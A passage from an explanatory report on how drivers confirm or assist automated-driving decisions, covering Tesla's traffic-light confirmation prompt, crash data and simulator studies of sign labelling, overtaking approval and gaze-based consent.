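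New Teslas in France recognise traffic lights and stop signs as standard, according to Tesla Mag's *FSD en Europe et en France* (2026, updated 20 November). Tesla's British support page also lists the feature, still as a beta. In Germany, it was the main addition in the paid FSD package in June 2026 because the country had not approved FSD itself, according to *Tesla Model 3* on the enthusiast site model3.info. In Jordan, it belongs to a paid package, according to Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, and in the United Arab Emirates Tesla lists it as "upcoming".

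Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which doesn't ask drivers to confirm at traffic lights, is spreading in Europe. The Netherlands approved it provisionally in April 2026, and Italy became the twelfth EU country to allow it on 20 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026). In October, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after years of criticism that "Full Self-Driving" promised too much, as dpa-AFX's *Tesla benennt nach Kritik Assistenzsystem in Europa um* reported.

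Some of Tesla's manuals don't clearly distinguish the two systems. The Dutch and Canadian manuals name FSD among the features under which the prompt appears, but their lists of operating conditions mention only cruise control and Autosteer. An owner with both systems could reasonably be unsure which one will show the prompt.

### Evidence from the road

The most detailed figures come from Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval. *Article 39* compares cars driving with FSD in North America to manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as emergency braking. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD, depending on the type of road. Tesla concedes that the comparison doesn't control for weather, time of day or traffic density, and that drivers choose when to switch FSD on. The comparison also has no separate group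 for drivers using cruise control with the confirmation prompt, so it cannot show whether the prompt prevents or causes collisions.

The dossier also includes more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, at traffic lights, roundabouts, pedestrian crossings and other road features. FSD passed 99.2% of the tests at intersections, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events in any of the tests. These results describe how well the software drives through junctions without driver confirmation.

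In one of the studies, which used Tesla's European engineering cars, more than 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check before FSD crossed the lane line in a lane change. The checks included looking at a mirror or out of a side window, but Tesla also counted a look at the car's screen, so a driver could be counted as having checked after looking only at the software's picture of the traffic. The study also concerns lane changes in the company's own test cars, so it provides little evidence about ordinary owners at traffic lights.

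US regulators have investigated how Teslas behave at red lights, but in connection with FSD. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a preliminary investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The regulator was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle, and four of them caused injuries. Some owners also complained that FSD misidentified signals or did not stop fully at red lights.

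A confirmation prompt might have prevented some of those six crashes. If the software had detected the light but misread its colour, the car would have stopped by default when the driver did nothing. But a driver who habitually pressed the pedal at every red line would have sent the car through anyway. The crash counts don't show how many drivers would have done nothing and how many would have pressed the pedal out of habit.

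A fatal crash in New Jersey is equally hard to interpret. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista and killed an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on. According to the manual, a car using Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control will stop at a stop sign it has recognised, even if the driver presses the accelerator early. The fact that driver assistance was on does not establish whether this feature was active or whether the camera recognised the sign.

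None of this evidence measures responses to the confirmation prompt separately. It doesn't include response times, the number of presses at red lights or where drivers were looking before they pressed. Tesla may be able to collect such data, because its cars record the press and the software's reading of the light, and Tesla says a camera in the rear-view mirror monitors the driver's attention. Matching this data to the actual colour of each light would show how often drivers confirm a light they haven't looked at.

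## Experiments in which drivers identify a sign or light for the car

Researchers at Ulm University ran two simulator studies in which they timed drivers' answers to a car's questions and counted the mistakes. In the first, from 2019, Walch and colleagues tested CooperationCaptcha and compared spoken answers with labels chosen on a touchscreen. In the second, from 2021, Colley and colleagues tested its successor, ORIAS, and compared naming a sign with telling the car what to do about it.

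### Labelling signs during a phone game

The 28 participants in the CooperationCaptcha experiment sat in a driving simulator and watched a video of a real drive through small towns and countryside. They came mainly from the university and were 25 years old on average. Walch and colleagues gave them a Tetris-like phone game to play, because people in automated cars will probably do something other than watch the road. Eight times per drive, about ten seconds before the car would reach an object, the system beeped and showed a picture of the object on the centre touchscreen. The video then slowed to imitate a car reducing its speed.

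Each participant took two drives, one with each version of the system. In the speech version, they tapped a microphone button and named the object, and an experimenter secretly did the speech recognition, a method known as Wizard of Oz. In the touch version, they tapped one of several suggested signs or a button for "other / irrelevant". On each drive, three of the eight objects mattered for driving. The other five did not, including a blue sign listing the places a town is twinned with.

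Participants took 4.0 seconds on average to choose a label and 5.4 seconds to answer by speech. When answering by speech, they took 3.2 seconds to press the microphone button and then talked for about 2.2 seconds. The shortest spoken answer, "Sign", lasted about a second. The longest lasted almost seven because the participant described what was on the sign and added that it was "not important for the ride". At 50 km/h, a car travels about 20 metres in the extra 1.4 seconds that speech took.

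Both averages are probably too favourable because they leave out cases where a participant took more than seven seconds to press a button, by which time the car had almost reached the object, or pressed the microphone button but said nothing. Walch and colleagues don't report how many such cases there were. A car has to be designed for these cases, since it must then act without an answer. The experimenter could also understand rambling replies, which real speech recognition might mishear or take longer to process.

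Participants rated the speech and touch versions almost equally, with median scores of 79 and 80 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and found neither very demanding. These ratings are weak evidence of safety, because people can find a system easy to use without using it accurately.

### Traffic lights named without their colour

When participants chose from suggested labels, they labelled 87.5% of the objects correctly. Spoken answers were harder to mark because some participants named the exact sign, some said what the car should do, and others said only "sign" or "irrelevant". Walch and colleagues accepted any of these answers as correct if it was true. By that generous standard, their tallies add up to 189 correct spoken answers out of 224, or 84%.

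For the six objects that mattered for driving, the tallies also show how many correct answers were specific, meaning they gave the sign's name or meaning, the light's state, or the action required. Up to 14 people could answer by speech for each object.

| Object | Correct spoken answers | Specific answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, first video | 14 | 11 |
| Traffic light, second video | 13 | 7 |
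| Traffic-light sign | 14 | 13 |
| Sign warning of children | 13 | 12 |
| Sign prohibiting motor vehicles | 9 | 6 |
| Delineator (a roadside marker post) | 1 | 0 |

All 27 correct answers about the two traffic lights identified the object as a traffic light, but nine of them gave neither the light's state nor the action required. Those nine would not help a car decide whether to stop, though they have some value as labels for training recognition software, which was one of the purposes of CooperationCaptcha. Similarly, only six of a possible 14 answers about the sign prohibiting motor vehicles would have given the car the sign's meaning.

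The wording of the question may explain some of these answers. The system asked participants to name an unrecognised object, and "traffic light" is a reasonable answer. A car that asks "What colour is the light?", or offers buttons for red, yellow and green, would make it harder to answer without giving a colour. ORIAS would ask again after such an answer, but a second question uses more of the time budget. The evidence on lights is limited because it comes from only two traffic lights.

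Participants using either version also did badly on a blinking traffic light. The touchscreen showed a still picture, in which a blinking lamp appears either lit or dark, so nobody could tell from the screen that it was blinking. Participants could have looked up and watched the light itself, but most didn't.

### Answering from the screen

After each drive, Walch and colleagues asked the participants about their strategy and what they had paid attention to. Of the 28 participants, 25 said they hardly looked at the road or didn't look at it at all, even when the system asked them for help. They answered from the picture on the touchscreen instead. This was true of both versions.

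These are the participants' own accounts, which Walch and colleagues did not check with an eye tracker. Participants also knew that nothing could hit them in a simulator, and the phone game gave them a reason to answer each question quickly. They were free to pause the game, but only four did so more than once per session. A driver in a real car might look up more often. Even so, the design directed participants' attention to the screen by displaying the question, the picture and the buttons together there.

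A driver who answers from the screen sees only what the camera has recorded. If low sun has washed out the lamps in the image, the driver sees washed-out lamps too, although a glance through the windscreen might show them clearly. The driver can then contribute judgement but no new evidence, which weakens one of the main reasons for asking someone in the car, their ability to see the scene independently.

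The 87.5% is also a limited guide to how people would answer real prompts, because Walch and colleagues chose the objects in advance and pretended that the software had failed to recognise them. A real car would ask mostly about objects that its camera had captured badly, and those pictures are harder for people as well. But the experiment included unfamiliar signs and signs with many near-identical versions, which participants found difficult even in ordinary footage. A car that asked only about the colour of a light would avoid those difficulties.

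### Naming the sign or choosing the action

For the ORIAS experiment, Colley and colleagues replaced the still picture with live video and moved the setting to a simulated town modelled on a real one in Germany. The 20 participants, 15 of them men, were aged 21 to 29. Each drove the same route twice and met the same eight signs, which the car supposedly could not recognise. They identified the signs on one drive and selected an action, such as slowing down, on the other. They could tap a button or speak, and an experimenter again took the place of speech recognition.

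Touch was much more popular. Participants used speech for only 33 of 320 answers, even though the microphone switched itself on. Colley and colleagues therefore learned little about spoken answers, and their results mainly compare two sets of touchscreen buttons:

| Measure | Naming the sign | Choosing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 5.9 s | 6.4 s |
| Correct answers out of 8, strict marking | 6.75 | 4.5 |
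| Correct answers out of 8, accepting "irrelevant" or "ignore" where valid | 7.30 | 6.80 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 82.5 | 72.9 |
| Mental demand, on a 20-point scale | 7.3 | 10.4 |

The difference in response time between naming signs and choosing actions was too small to rule out chance. Naming was clearly more accurate under strict marking, but that marking exaggerates the gap because some signs did not concern cars, and a driver who told the car to ignore them was right. When Colley and colleagues counted these answers as correct, the average score out of eight rose by 2.3 for choosing actions and by 0.55 for naming. That left a difference of half an answer per drive, with mistakes on about 9% of questions when participants named signs and 15% when they chose actions.

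Naming the sign was probably easier because the driver only had to match it to a picture. One participant said it was "much more pleasant" to help only with recognition and leave the decision to the car. Participants also trusted the naming version more. Colley and colleagues suggest this is because its buttons showed the software's candidate signs. Several signs could have led to a button offering 20 km/h, so the driver could not see how the software had arrived at that speed.

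Choosing an action did have an advantage with one yellow sign that did not apply to cars, because participants could quickly see that it was irrelevant but took longer to find its exact name among several similar signs. The right question therefore depends on what is hard about the object, and there is no need to ask for a sign's exact name if the driver can tell at a glance that it doesn't matter.

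After the drives, Colley and colleagues asked participants what they would spontaneously have told the car at each sign. Many described the sign, while 44 responses amounted to "ignore" and 31 would have changed the speed. One participant would have ignored a sign warning of children, but only "as no children are visible". If the car recorded only "ignore" without that condition, it might keep the same speed after a child appeared.

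Naming has a further advantage for traffic lights. If the driver reports that the light is green, the software can still check for pedestrians and cross traffic before it proceeds. An instruction to go is as ambiguous as a press of Tesla's pedal. This advantage is inferred from the design, because the ORIAS experiment included only signs.

The experiment was easier than real driving in other ways. Colley and colleagues left out other cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and they gave participants no distracting task, such as a phone game. One participant pointed out that a car approaching from behind would make answering more stressful. When participants named signs, the screen always included a correct option. A real car that does not recognise a sign may offer only wrong suggestions, and the study does not show whether drivers would reject them all or tap the one that looked closest. Participants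 also saw each sign on both drives, so they may have remembered some on the second.

### Whether the answers would come in time

At 50 km/h with 100 metres of sight, the ORIAS time budget of 10 seconds leaves 4.4 seconds before the car begins to brake gently. The average answer in the experiment took longer, so the car would usually have begun braking before the driver finished answering.

The car's speed when the answer arrives follows from its deceleration. Naming the sign took 5.9 seconds, so the car would have been braking for about 1.4 seconds. At 2.5 metres per second squared, it would have lost 3.6 metres per second, or 13 km/h, and slowed to 37 km/h. For the car to receive the same answer before braking, it would have to ask 120 metres from the object. It covers 81 metres in the 5.9 seconds and needs another 39 to stop. The same calculation for all four ways of answering gives:

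| Way of answering | Average response time | Speed when the answer arrives | Distance needed to avoid braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a label, CooperationCaptcha | 4.0 s | 50 km/h | 94 m |
| Speaking, CooperationCaptcha | 5.4 s | 41 km/h | 114 m |
| Naming the sign, ORIAS | 5.9 s | 37 km/h | 120 m |
| Choosing the action, ORIAS | 6.4 s | 32 km/h | 128 m |

Only the fastest method fits within the 100 metres. The times from the two experiments are not strictly comparable, because the CooperationCaptcha averages exclude very late answers and the participants in that experiment watched a slowed video.

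Some drivers are slower than these averages. An answer one standard deviation slower than the ORIAS average for naming would take 7.9 seconds, and by then the car would have slowed to about 19 km/h. Slowing down would be partly right if the unrecognised object was a 30 km/h sign, but unnecessary if it was a green light or a sign about twin towns.

A car could start slowing as soon as it asks, as CooperationCaptcha does. Colley and colleagues note that this would give the driver more time to answer, and that feeling the car slow would also notify the driver. A car that braked evenly over the whole 100 metres would take 14.4 seconds to stop, instead of 10 if it waited before braking. But after 5.9 seconds it would have slowed to 30 km/h rather than 37 km/h. A very slow answer would be more likely to arrive in time, but braking early would delay the car and the traffic behind it a little more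 whenever the driver answered at an ordinary speed.

Slowing the car can also make the driver feel rushed. One ORIAS participant felt that the car was losing speed until they decided, and that this pressured them to decide so the journey could continue normally. Tesla's slowing at green lights may have the same effect.

### Designing the screen and the default

Walch and colleagues recommended live video after seeing the trouble with the blinking light, and Colley and colleagues adopted it. The video stays on the screen throughout the drive, so the driver does not have to work out what it shows when a question appears. Live video should show that a light is blinking, but it may also give drivers another reason to keep looking at the screen. The ORIAS study did not measure where participants looked. Two participants asked for the video to appear in the instrument display behind the steering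 wheel, from which a driver needs only a short glance to see the road.

The touch version of CooperationCaptcha had one button for both "other" and "irrelevant", and Walch and colleagues concluded that the two should be separate. The car can ignore an irrelevant sign, but an "other" sign may be a speed limit that the software failed to suggest and that must still be identified. ORIAS has a button for each, and a driver who selects "other" has to name the object aloud. This combines the speed of touch with the wider range of speech, as Walch and colleagues had also proposed.

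A short list of suggestions is quicker to read. Brand, Baumann and Schmitz (2024) report in *Bridging system limits with human–machine‑cooperation* that in an earlier experiment by the Ulm group, in which a broken-down car blocked the road, participants took longer when they had more manoeuvres to choose from and when they answered by speech. But a shorter list is also more likely to leave out the correct sign. This is hardly a problem for traffic lights, because a few buttons can cover every state.

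Drivers also need a way to correct a mistake. Walch and colleagues were mainly concerned about errors in recognizing spoken answers, but people can also tap the wrong button. ORIAS lets drivers withdraw an answer by lifting a finger from the button, but Colley and colleagues left this feature out of their experiment because they wanted to measure participants' first answers. The results therefore don't show how many mistakes drivers would have noticed and corrected in time.

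If the driver does not answer, ORIAS stops the car and asks the driver to take over. When the driver wants to return to automated driving, the system asks about the object again unless it already has the information it needs. Asking again is useful if the object was a speed limit that still applies further down the road. Walch and colleagues suggested keeping the question on the screen even after the car has passed the object, so that the driver could still supply a label for training the software. However, this would occupy the driver with an object that may no longer affect the journey.

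Designers can reduce the number of questions by having the car ask only about objects that matter. The US patent *System for autonomously or partially autonomously driving a vehicle with communication module* (2021) describes a car that determines which unclear objects affect the current traffic situation, then asks the driver about those. It can mention an object's position so that the driver does not have to search for it. Selecting objects this way works well for pedestrians, whose position shows whether they could step into the car's path, but it is harder for unreadable signs, because the car may have to read a sign before it can tell whether the sign matters. Five of the eight objects on each CooperationCaptcha drive were irrelevant, and the simulated car asked about all of them.

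### Later experiments with pedestrians and gestures

Later researchers applied the idea to different tasks instead of repeating the Ulm experiments with signs and lights. In a Japanese simulator study, *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction* (Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023), the car asked whether a person at the roadside meant to cross. The 18 participants were aged 22 to 55, a wider range than in the ORIAS study. They played Tetris on a phone while the car drove, and the three best players got extra snacks.

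When the car could not judge a pedestrian's intention, it assumed the person would cross and sounded an alert six seconds before it would start braking. If the person was facing away from the road or looking at a phone, the participant could correct the assumption by touching the pedestrian on a screen or pressing a button on the steering wheel. Otherwise the participant only had to let the car stop. At 50 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in six seconds. The car started braking about 50 metres from the pedestrian, so the alert had to sound about 133 metres away, a third further than the sensor range Colley and colleagues assumed for ORIAS.

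Kuribayashi and colleagues compared these two methods with pressing the accelerator to override the braking, which participants did with or without a display of what the software had recognised. The car kept the steadiest speed when participants touched the pedestrian on the screen. Differences in minimum speed, average speed and the safety margin to crossing pedestrians were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that participants intervened more accurately when they corrected the software's reading than when they used the accelerator.

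They also found that showing participants what the software had recognised could divide their attention and make their interventions worse. This explanation fits the touchscreen's advantage, because participants who touched the pedestrian saw the information and the control in the same place, whereas those who used the steering-wheel button or the pedal had to connect the two. For a car that asks about a traffic light, this suggests highlighting the light and placing the answer buttons close to it, although that does not solve the problem of drivers who never look through the windscreen.

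The scoring in this experiment couldn't show whether participants were paying attention in trials where the pedestrian really was about to cross. The correct response in those trials was to do nothing, so a participant who had missed the alert entirely would have scored as well as one who had looked carefully and decided to let the car stop. The car was designed to stop by default so that the pedestrian would be protected in both cases.

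The design limits the human's task to removing false alarms. Kuribayashi and colleagues reason that people are bad at noticing what software has missed, so the car should be overcautious and ask them only whether an apparent danger is real. They intended the car to brake in an emergency if a participant wrongly dismissed a pedestrian as a false alarm, but they did not build this safeguard into the simulator. A similar safeguard would be harder to build for traffic lights. As a car gets closer to a pedestrian, its sensors can detect the person stepping into the road. If a driver wrongly reports that a red light is green, the car may not be able to detect the mistake until cross traffic appears.

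*Strong Together* (2020) tested another simulator design, in which the driver starts the exchange. An automated car waits for up to 30 seconds at a crosswalk because a person is standing there, and a driver who sees that the person does not want to cross can tell it to go. In one version the driver presses "Go" or "Stop", and in the other the car explains why it is waiting and asks about the person. Participants felt more competent and more in control than when the car drove without their help. A driver who starts the exchange has presumably already noticed the situation, but may also be acting out of impatience. The design does not help when the car is unsure and the driver is absorbed in a game, because the driver has to act first.

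Brand and colleagues tested an older group, 36 people with an average age of 45, and removed the time pressure by having the simulated car stop before it asked for help. The car asked when, for example, it could not interpret a pedestrian's wave or an oncoming driver's flashing headlights. Participants found pressing a single button more convenient than driving past manually, but they preferred to do more of the driving themselves in situations that felt less safe. The researchers recorded ratings and preferences but, unlike the work from Ulm, reported no response times or error rates.

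## Experiments in which drivers approve an overtaking manoeuvre

An automated car stuck behind a slower vehicle can detect that the vehicle is blocking its view of the oncoming lane. The question "Would you like to overtake?" therefore doesn't depend on calibration, unlike a question about a doubtful sign or light. The driver can often see further than the car, especially on bends and slopes.

The driver has to check a long stretch of road before approving the manoeuvre. Walch and colleagues tested this prompt in a simulator at Ulm University in 2019, with the automated car following 18 metres behind a slower vehicle travelling at 70 km/h. To pull back in with the same gap, the car has to gain about 45 metres, including the length of both vehicles. At 100 km/h that takes 5.4 seconds, during which an oncoming car at the same speed gets 300 metres closer. The simulated sensors reached only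 200 metres, so even with an open view the car couldn't have confirmed in advance that the road was clear for the whole manoeuvre.

### Twelve clear roads, then an oncoming car

The 32 participants came from the university and were 24 years old on average. While the car drove, they did a memory task on the touchscreen. A new letter appeared every 2.5 seconds, and they had to indicate whether it matched the previous letter or, in a harder version, the one before that. Walch and colleagues promised them two euros extra for doing the task well. When the car reached a slower vehicle, the overtaking question replaced the letters. None of the car's displays showed oncoming traffic, and participants could see vehicles behind them only in the mirrors.

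Each participant first approved twelve overtaking manoeuvres. Oncoming cars sometimes passed while the participant was doing the letter memory task, but the oncoming lane was always clear when the car asked for approval. Another vehicle followed the automated car and never tried to overtake. Walch and colleagues expected this routine to make people inattentive. Half of the approvals came within 2.4 seconds of the question, and the harder memory task did not slow the approvals.

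The participants then started what they thought was another ordinary set of drives. This time, an oncoming car was 246 metres away and travelling at 100 km/h when the question appeared. The two cars were closing at 170 km/h, or 47 metres per second, and would meet after about 5.2 seconds, so the right response was to wait at least that long. If a participant approved after the usual 2.4 seconds, the oncoming car would be about 130 metres away. The lane change took two to three seconds, so the automated car would reach the oncoming lane at about the moment the two cars met.

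Only eight of the 32 participants waited:

| What happened | Click to approve (16 people) | Hold to approve (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant waited for the oncoming car to pass | 4 | 4 |
| The participant approved too early and cancelled in time | 1 | 3 |
| The car had to cancel once | 5 | 8 |
| The car had to cancel twice | 6 | 1 |

The car therefore had to intervene for 20 people, or 62.5%. The median approval time in this trial was 2.5 seconds, hardly longer than on a clear road, which suggests that many participants answered at their usual pace.

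This result is not an estimate of how often drivers would make the mistake on a real road. Walch and colleagues wanted to study wrong approvals, so they chose a gap of 18 metres to restrict the participants' view, and several participants complained about it. The simulator did not move, and nobody could get hurt. Some participants may also have pressed the button repeatedly until the car accepted, knowing that the car would prevent a collision. Walch and colleagues recommend that a real system ask earlier, keep a longer gap and move towards the centre of the road to give the driver a better view.

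### Glances ahead and behind

Participants looked mostly at the road ahead between the question and the answer, according to the eye tracker. In the CooperationCaptcha experiment, most participants said they had answered from a picture on the touchscreen, but the overtaking prompt had no picture, so participants had to look up. After the memory task disappeared, people who had just done the harder version kept their eyes on the touchscreen slightly longer, for a median of 0.14 seconds compared with zero after the easier version.

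Participants checked behind them much less. An overtaking driver needs to know whether the vehicle behind is also pulling out, but participants rarely used the side mirrors. In the trial with the oncoming car, only six of the 27 people with usable eye-tracking data looked in the rear-view mirror before their first input. On clear roads, participants had looked in it for significantly longer. The oncoming car may have drawn their attention away from the mirror.

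Walch and colleagues recommend monitoring where the driver looks and rejecting an approval if the driver has not checked the traffic. The system could also ask the driver to look behind. Gaze monitoring would detect when a driver had not checked the mirrors, but it might still accept many of the wrong approvals in this experiment. Participants generally did look ahead, and an eye tracker cannot determine whether a driver who looked past the vehicle in front noticed the oncoming car.

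### How either side cancels

Either the driver or the car can cancel during the two to three seconds of the lane change. When the car cancels, it plays a sound and announces "Cancel, contraflow!" The question appears again after any cancellation.

When the car cancelled, the oncoming vehicle was 75 metres away on average, or 1.6 seconds from meeting it. In the closest case the distance was 47 centimetres, presumably because the participant had approved just as the vehicle was about to pass. When the car had to cancel, the oncoming vehicle had typically been less than 90 metres away at the moment of approval, compared with 170 to 190 metres when participants cancelled themselves. Walch and colleagues see this as a sensible division of labour, because a driver can spot a distant vehicle before the sensors do, while the sensors react quickly to a close one.

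The safeguard may also encourage careless answers. After the car had cancelled twice, one participant admitted that "one clicks too thoughtless on the overtake button". Another said that seeing the car cancel had substantially increased their trust in the system. A third had tried approving and cancelling to find out whether anything was coming.

*Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Walch, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which 18 participants approved overtaking a slow car, passing a stationary one and merging at a T-junction. It compared three ways of approving: a single tap, a button that stayed inactive for 3.5 to 6 seconds, and a two-step method in which the participant first chose to plan the manoeuvre and then pressed a second button labelled "lane free".

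Participants used each version 54 times in total. With the single tap, one wrong approval led to a head-on collision, two overtaking manoeuvres on stretches with a poor view finished just in time, and one participant cancelled a merge into traffic. With the delayed button, there was one head-on collision and one cancelled merge. There were no critical situations with the "lane free" version. None of the six incidents happened on a participant's first drive with a version, so unfamiliarity with the buttons is an unlikely explanation.

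The numbers are too small to establish that the second button prevents errors, but it plausibly might, because pressing "lane free" requires the driver to state a fact about the road, whereas pressing "overtake now" only expresses what the driver wants. The delay gives the driver more time without requiring such a statement. Most participants found the single tap easiest to understand, but for overtaking, participants most often chose the "lane free" version as suitable. This version did not lower usability ratings or increase reported workload.

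### Clicking or holding

In the 2019 experiment, participants approved the overtaking manoeuvre in two ways. In the click version, they tapped a button once, and it turned into a cancel button. In the hold version, they kept a finger on the button until a sound signalled that the car had reached the oncoming lane, and lifting the finger sooner cancelled the manoeuvre.

Walch, Mühl and colleagues (2018), in *Click or Hold*, had already compared the two versions with 16 participants. Clicking scored 91.6 out of 100 for usability and holding scored 84.5, perhaps because holding takes more effort. Fourteen of the 16 would not have preferred overtaking manually to using either version. The 2019 participants also rated clicking higher after the drives on clear roads (median 90 versus 85), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the trial with the oncoming car. The two sets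 of ratings may not be independent, because the 2018 sessions followed the same procedure and ended with a trial with oncoming traffic. Walch and colleagues left the results of that trial for later analysis.

Holding seemed to have a clear advantage over clicking when participants had to cancel. The median time from a wrong approval to the participant's own cancellation was 0.12 seconds with holding and 2.04 seconds with clicking. At a closing speed of 47 metres per second, the cars get about 90 metres closer in the extra time. A participant who takes two seconds to find and press the cancel button may already be most of the way into the oncoming lane. One participant in the hold version said he had lifted his finger by reflex when the oncoming car startled him, and that he would have thought of clicking again far too late.

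However, the comparison is based on five cancellations with holding and three with clicking. A time of 0.12 seconds is also suspiciously short, since people normally need longer to react to something they have just seen. Walch and colleagues discarded four other cancellations in the hold version because the touchscreen had probably lost contact with the finger. Those came about 0.15 seconds after approval, with no oncoming vehicle present. Some of the five they kept may have had the same cause. A participant may also have noticed the oncoming car while already reaching for the button.

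Losing contact is fairly harmless here because the car only returns to its lane and prompts the driver again, but it could happen often on a bumpy road. Walch and colleagues suggest ignoring very short releases, which would lose some of the speed advantage, or using a physical button where the driver's arm can rest.

Holding the button did not make participants better at deciding when to approve. Four people in each group waited, and the car had to cancel for eleven people who clicked and nine who held, a difference that could easily be chance. Repeated mistakes were more common with clicking, as the car had to cancel twice for six people who clicked and one who held. Several participants said that holding the button made them feel more involved, which may have made them more careful after the first cancellation, but the experiment did not test this.

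### Giving the driver a better view

A driver stuck behind a van usually edges towards the centre line to look past it. In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen, Figalová and Baumann (2022) let participants in an automated car do the same before deciding whether to approve an overtaking manoeuvre, using a function called Sneak Peek. Participants could shift the car sideways within its lane with a touchscreen slider or by turning the steering wheel, which vibrated or pushed back at the limit. They approved the manoeuvre by pressing a touchscreen button or setting the left indicator.

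The 27 participants each received 18 offers to overtake. They used Sneak Peek in 83% of trials and eventually accepted almost 98% of the offers. They used it 64% of the time when the van drove on the right of its lane, where it blocked less of the view, and more than 90% of the time when the van was in the centre or on the left. This suggests that they moved the car to see better and not just because the option existed.

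Five approvals were wrong, meaning that an oncoming vehicle had to brake or the cars collided. That is about 1% of approvals, far below the error rate in the 2019 trial, but the conditions were much easier. The car made its offer 45 metres behind the van instead of 18, and Pichen and colleagues describe no memory task beforehand. Every participant could also use Sneak Peek in every trial, so the experiment cannot show how many mistakes the function prevented.

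The choice of controls affected where people looked. Between the offer and the approval, participants spent 97% of their looking time on the oncoming road when they used the steering wheel and indicator, and 77% when they used the touchscreen. They took 6.9 seconds to approve with the wheel and 14.3 seconds with the touchscreen. A slow answer only delays an overtaking manoeuvre, but at a traffic light, 14 seconds would exceed the 10-second time budget for ORIAS.

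Participants preferred the steering wheel overall, by 19 to four, because they did not have to look at it. But 15 participants preferred the touchscreen button for approval, and some pointed out that the indicator already has another meaning. A designer could use the steering wheel for looking and a separate button for approving, ideally one that drivers can find by touch.

### Does the driver look if the car does the steering?

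A driver who only has to approve an overtaking manoeuvre may decide less carefully than one who has to perform it. Leitner, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that drivers chose to overtake more often, and decided faster, when the car would perform the manoeuvre. But they took longer to decide on automated overtaking when the situation was more critical, so they were not simply agreeing to everything.

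*Visual Attention Patterns in Automated and Manual Lane Change Maneuvers* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,473 lane changes on real motorways. Drivers made some of them manually, and in the others a Tesla steered into the next lane when the driver prompted it. Before and during automated lane changes, drivers looked at the next lane and over their shoulder less often than in manual ones, and at the rear-view mirror more often. The extra mirror glances may not have made up for the difference, because a mirror does not show everything that a look over the shoulder does. But drivers may prompt the car mainly when traffic is light and a lane change needs less checking.

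Approving manoeuvres may still keep drivers more attentive than having nothing to do. In *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes* (Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2021), 85 drivers in a BMW simulator could answer quiz questions while the car drove. One version of the car changed lanes by itself, while another offered a lane change, which the driver started by holding the wheel and setting the indicator. Between lane changes, drivers spent 14.4% of the time looking at the road and mirrors in the version with offers, compared with 10.5% in the fully automatic version. The researchers always kept the next lane free, so starting a lane change was never a mistake. Drivers rated the fully automatic version more satisfying and more useful.

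### Making the glance a condition

*Shift the gaze*, by Illgner, Miličić and Baumann, tested a car that requires the driver to look before it moves. The participants, 124 BMW employees who did not develop automated driving functions, supervised a Level 2 car at roundabouts, yield signs and traffic lights in a moving simulator. For one group, the car stopped at the line unless the driver pressed the accelerator or a button on the steering wheel. For the other, the car proceeded without a press once the junction seemed clear and the driver had looked in the required directions, which at a roundabout were left and straight ahead. An experimenter watched the driver and secretly triggered the manoeuvre, so the study did not test whether software could judge the glances.

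The researchers also programmed the car to make mistakes. The gaze-based car twice set off when another vehicle had priority, at a roundabout and at a yield sign, and every participant in that group stopped it. Drivers in both groups also intervened when the car misread traffic lights, including three red ones. These drivers did much better than the participants in the 2019 overtaking trial, but their job was to supervise the car throughout, whereas the overtaking participants had been absorbed in a memory task and had a van-sized gap in their view. The two priority mistakes could not occur in the group that pressed to confirm, so the study does not show which method leads to fewer wrong approvals.

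Illgner and colleagues recorded where 54 participants looked from four seconds before the car received its confirmation to four seconds after. When drivers wanted to proceed, the share looking towards the path the car was about to take rose by about 6.5 percentage points per second. At the roundabout where the car wrongly set off, that share fell by 6.6 points per second as drivers looked towards the hazard. A car could therefore treat a look at its planned path, after a check for crossing traffic, as a sign that the driver wants to go.

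The gaze measurement was too coarse to show exactly what drivers were looking at. The eye tracker was off by about five degrees, and for a right turn, any gaze between straight ahead and 58 degrees to the right counted as looking at the path. Gaze is also easy to misread as consent, since drivers look at the road ahead for many reasons.

Illgner and colleagues therefore want drivers to be able to correct the car easily. In most current systems, pressing the brake switches the automation off. When braking left the automation on, participants using the gaze-based system braked in 25% of potentially hazardous situations, such as when a pedestrian stood beside a crossing, compared with 13% when braking switched it off. Like lifting a finger from the overtaking button, a light press on the brake lets a driver withdraw consent without taking over all of the driving.

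### Predictions that drivers volunteer

In a prototype from Honda Research Institute Europe, described in *Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022), the driver offers information without waiting for the car to ask. The prototype builds on existing motorway software that uses other vehicles' positions, speeds and accelerations to predict when they will change lanes. The software does not recognise, for example, that a truck's lane is about to end and that the truck may push into a small gap.

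A driver who expects a vehicle to cut in looks at it and taps the steering wheel twice. An eye tracker identifies the vehicle, which turns red on the display, and the software adds the driver's prediction to its own assessment. The software then decides whether to slow down, change lanes or continue as before. In an earlier version, drivers confirmed the selection by speaking, which could be too slow when the other vehicle was approaching quickly.

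Fifteen participants drove through simulated motorway scenes with and without the function. The scenes included merging traffic, a tailgating car and a drunk driver. Participants gave an average of 9.75 inputs each, about one per scene. With the function on, the car came within two seconds of the vehicle ahead 4.8 times on average, compared with 7.0 without it. Wang and colleagues chose scenes that were hard for the software to predict, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic.

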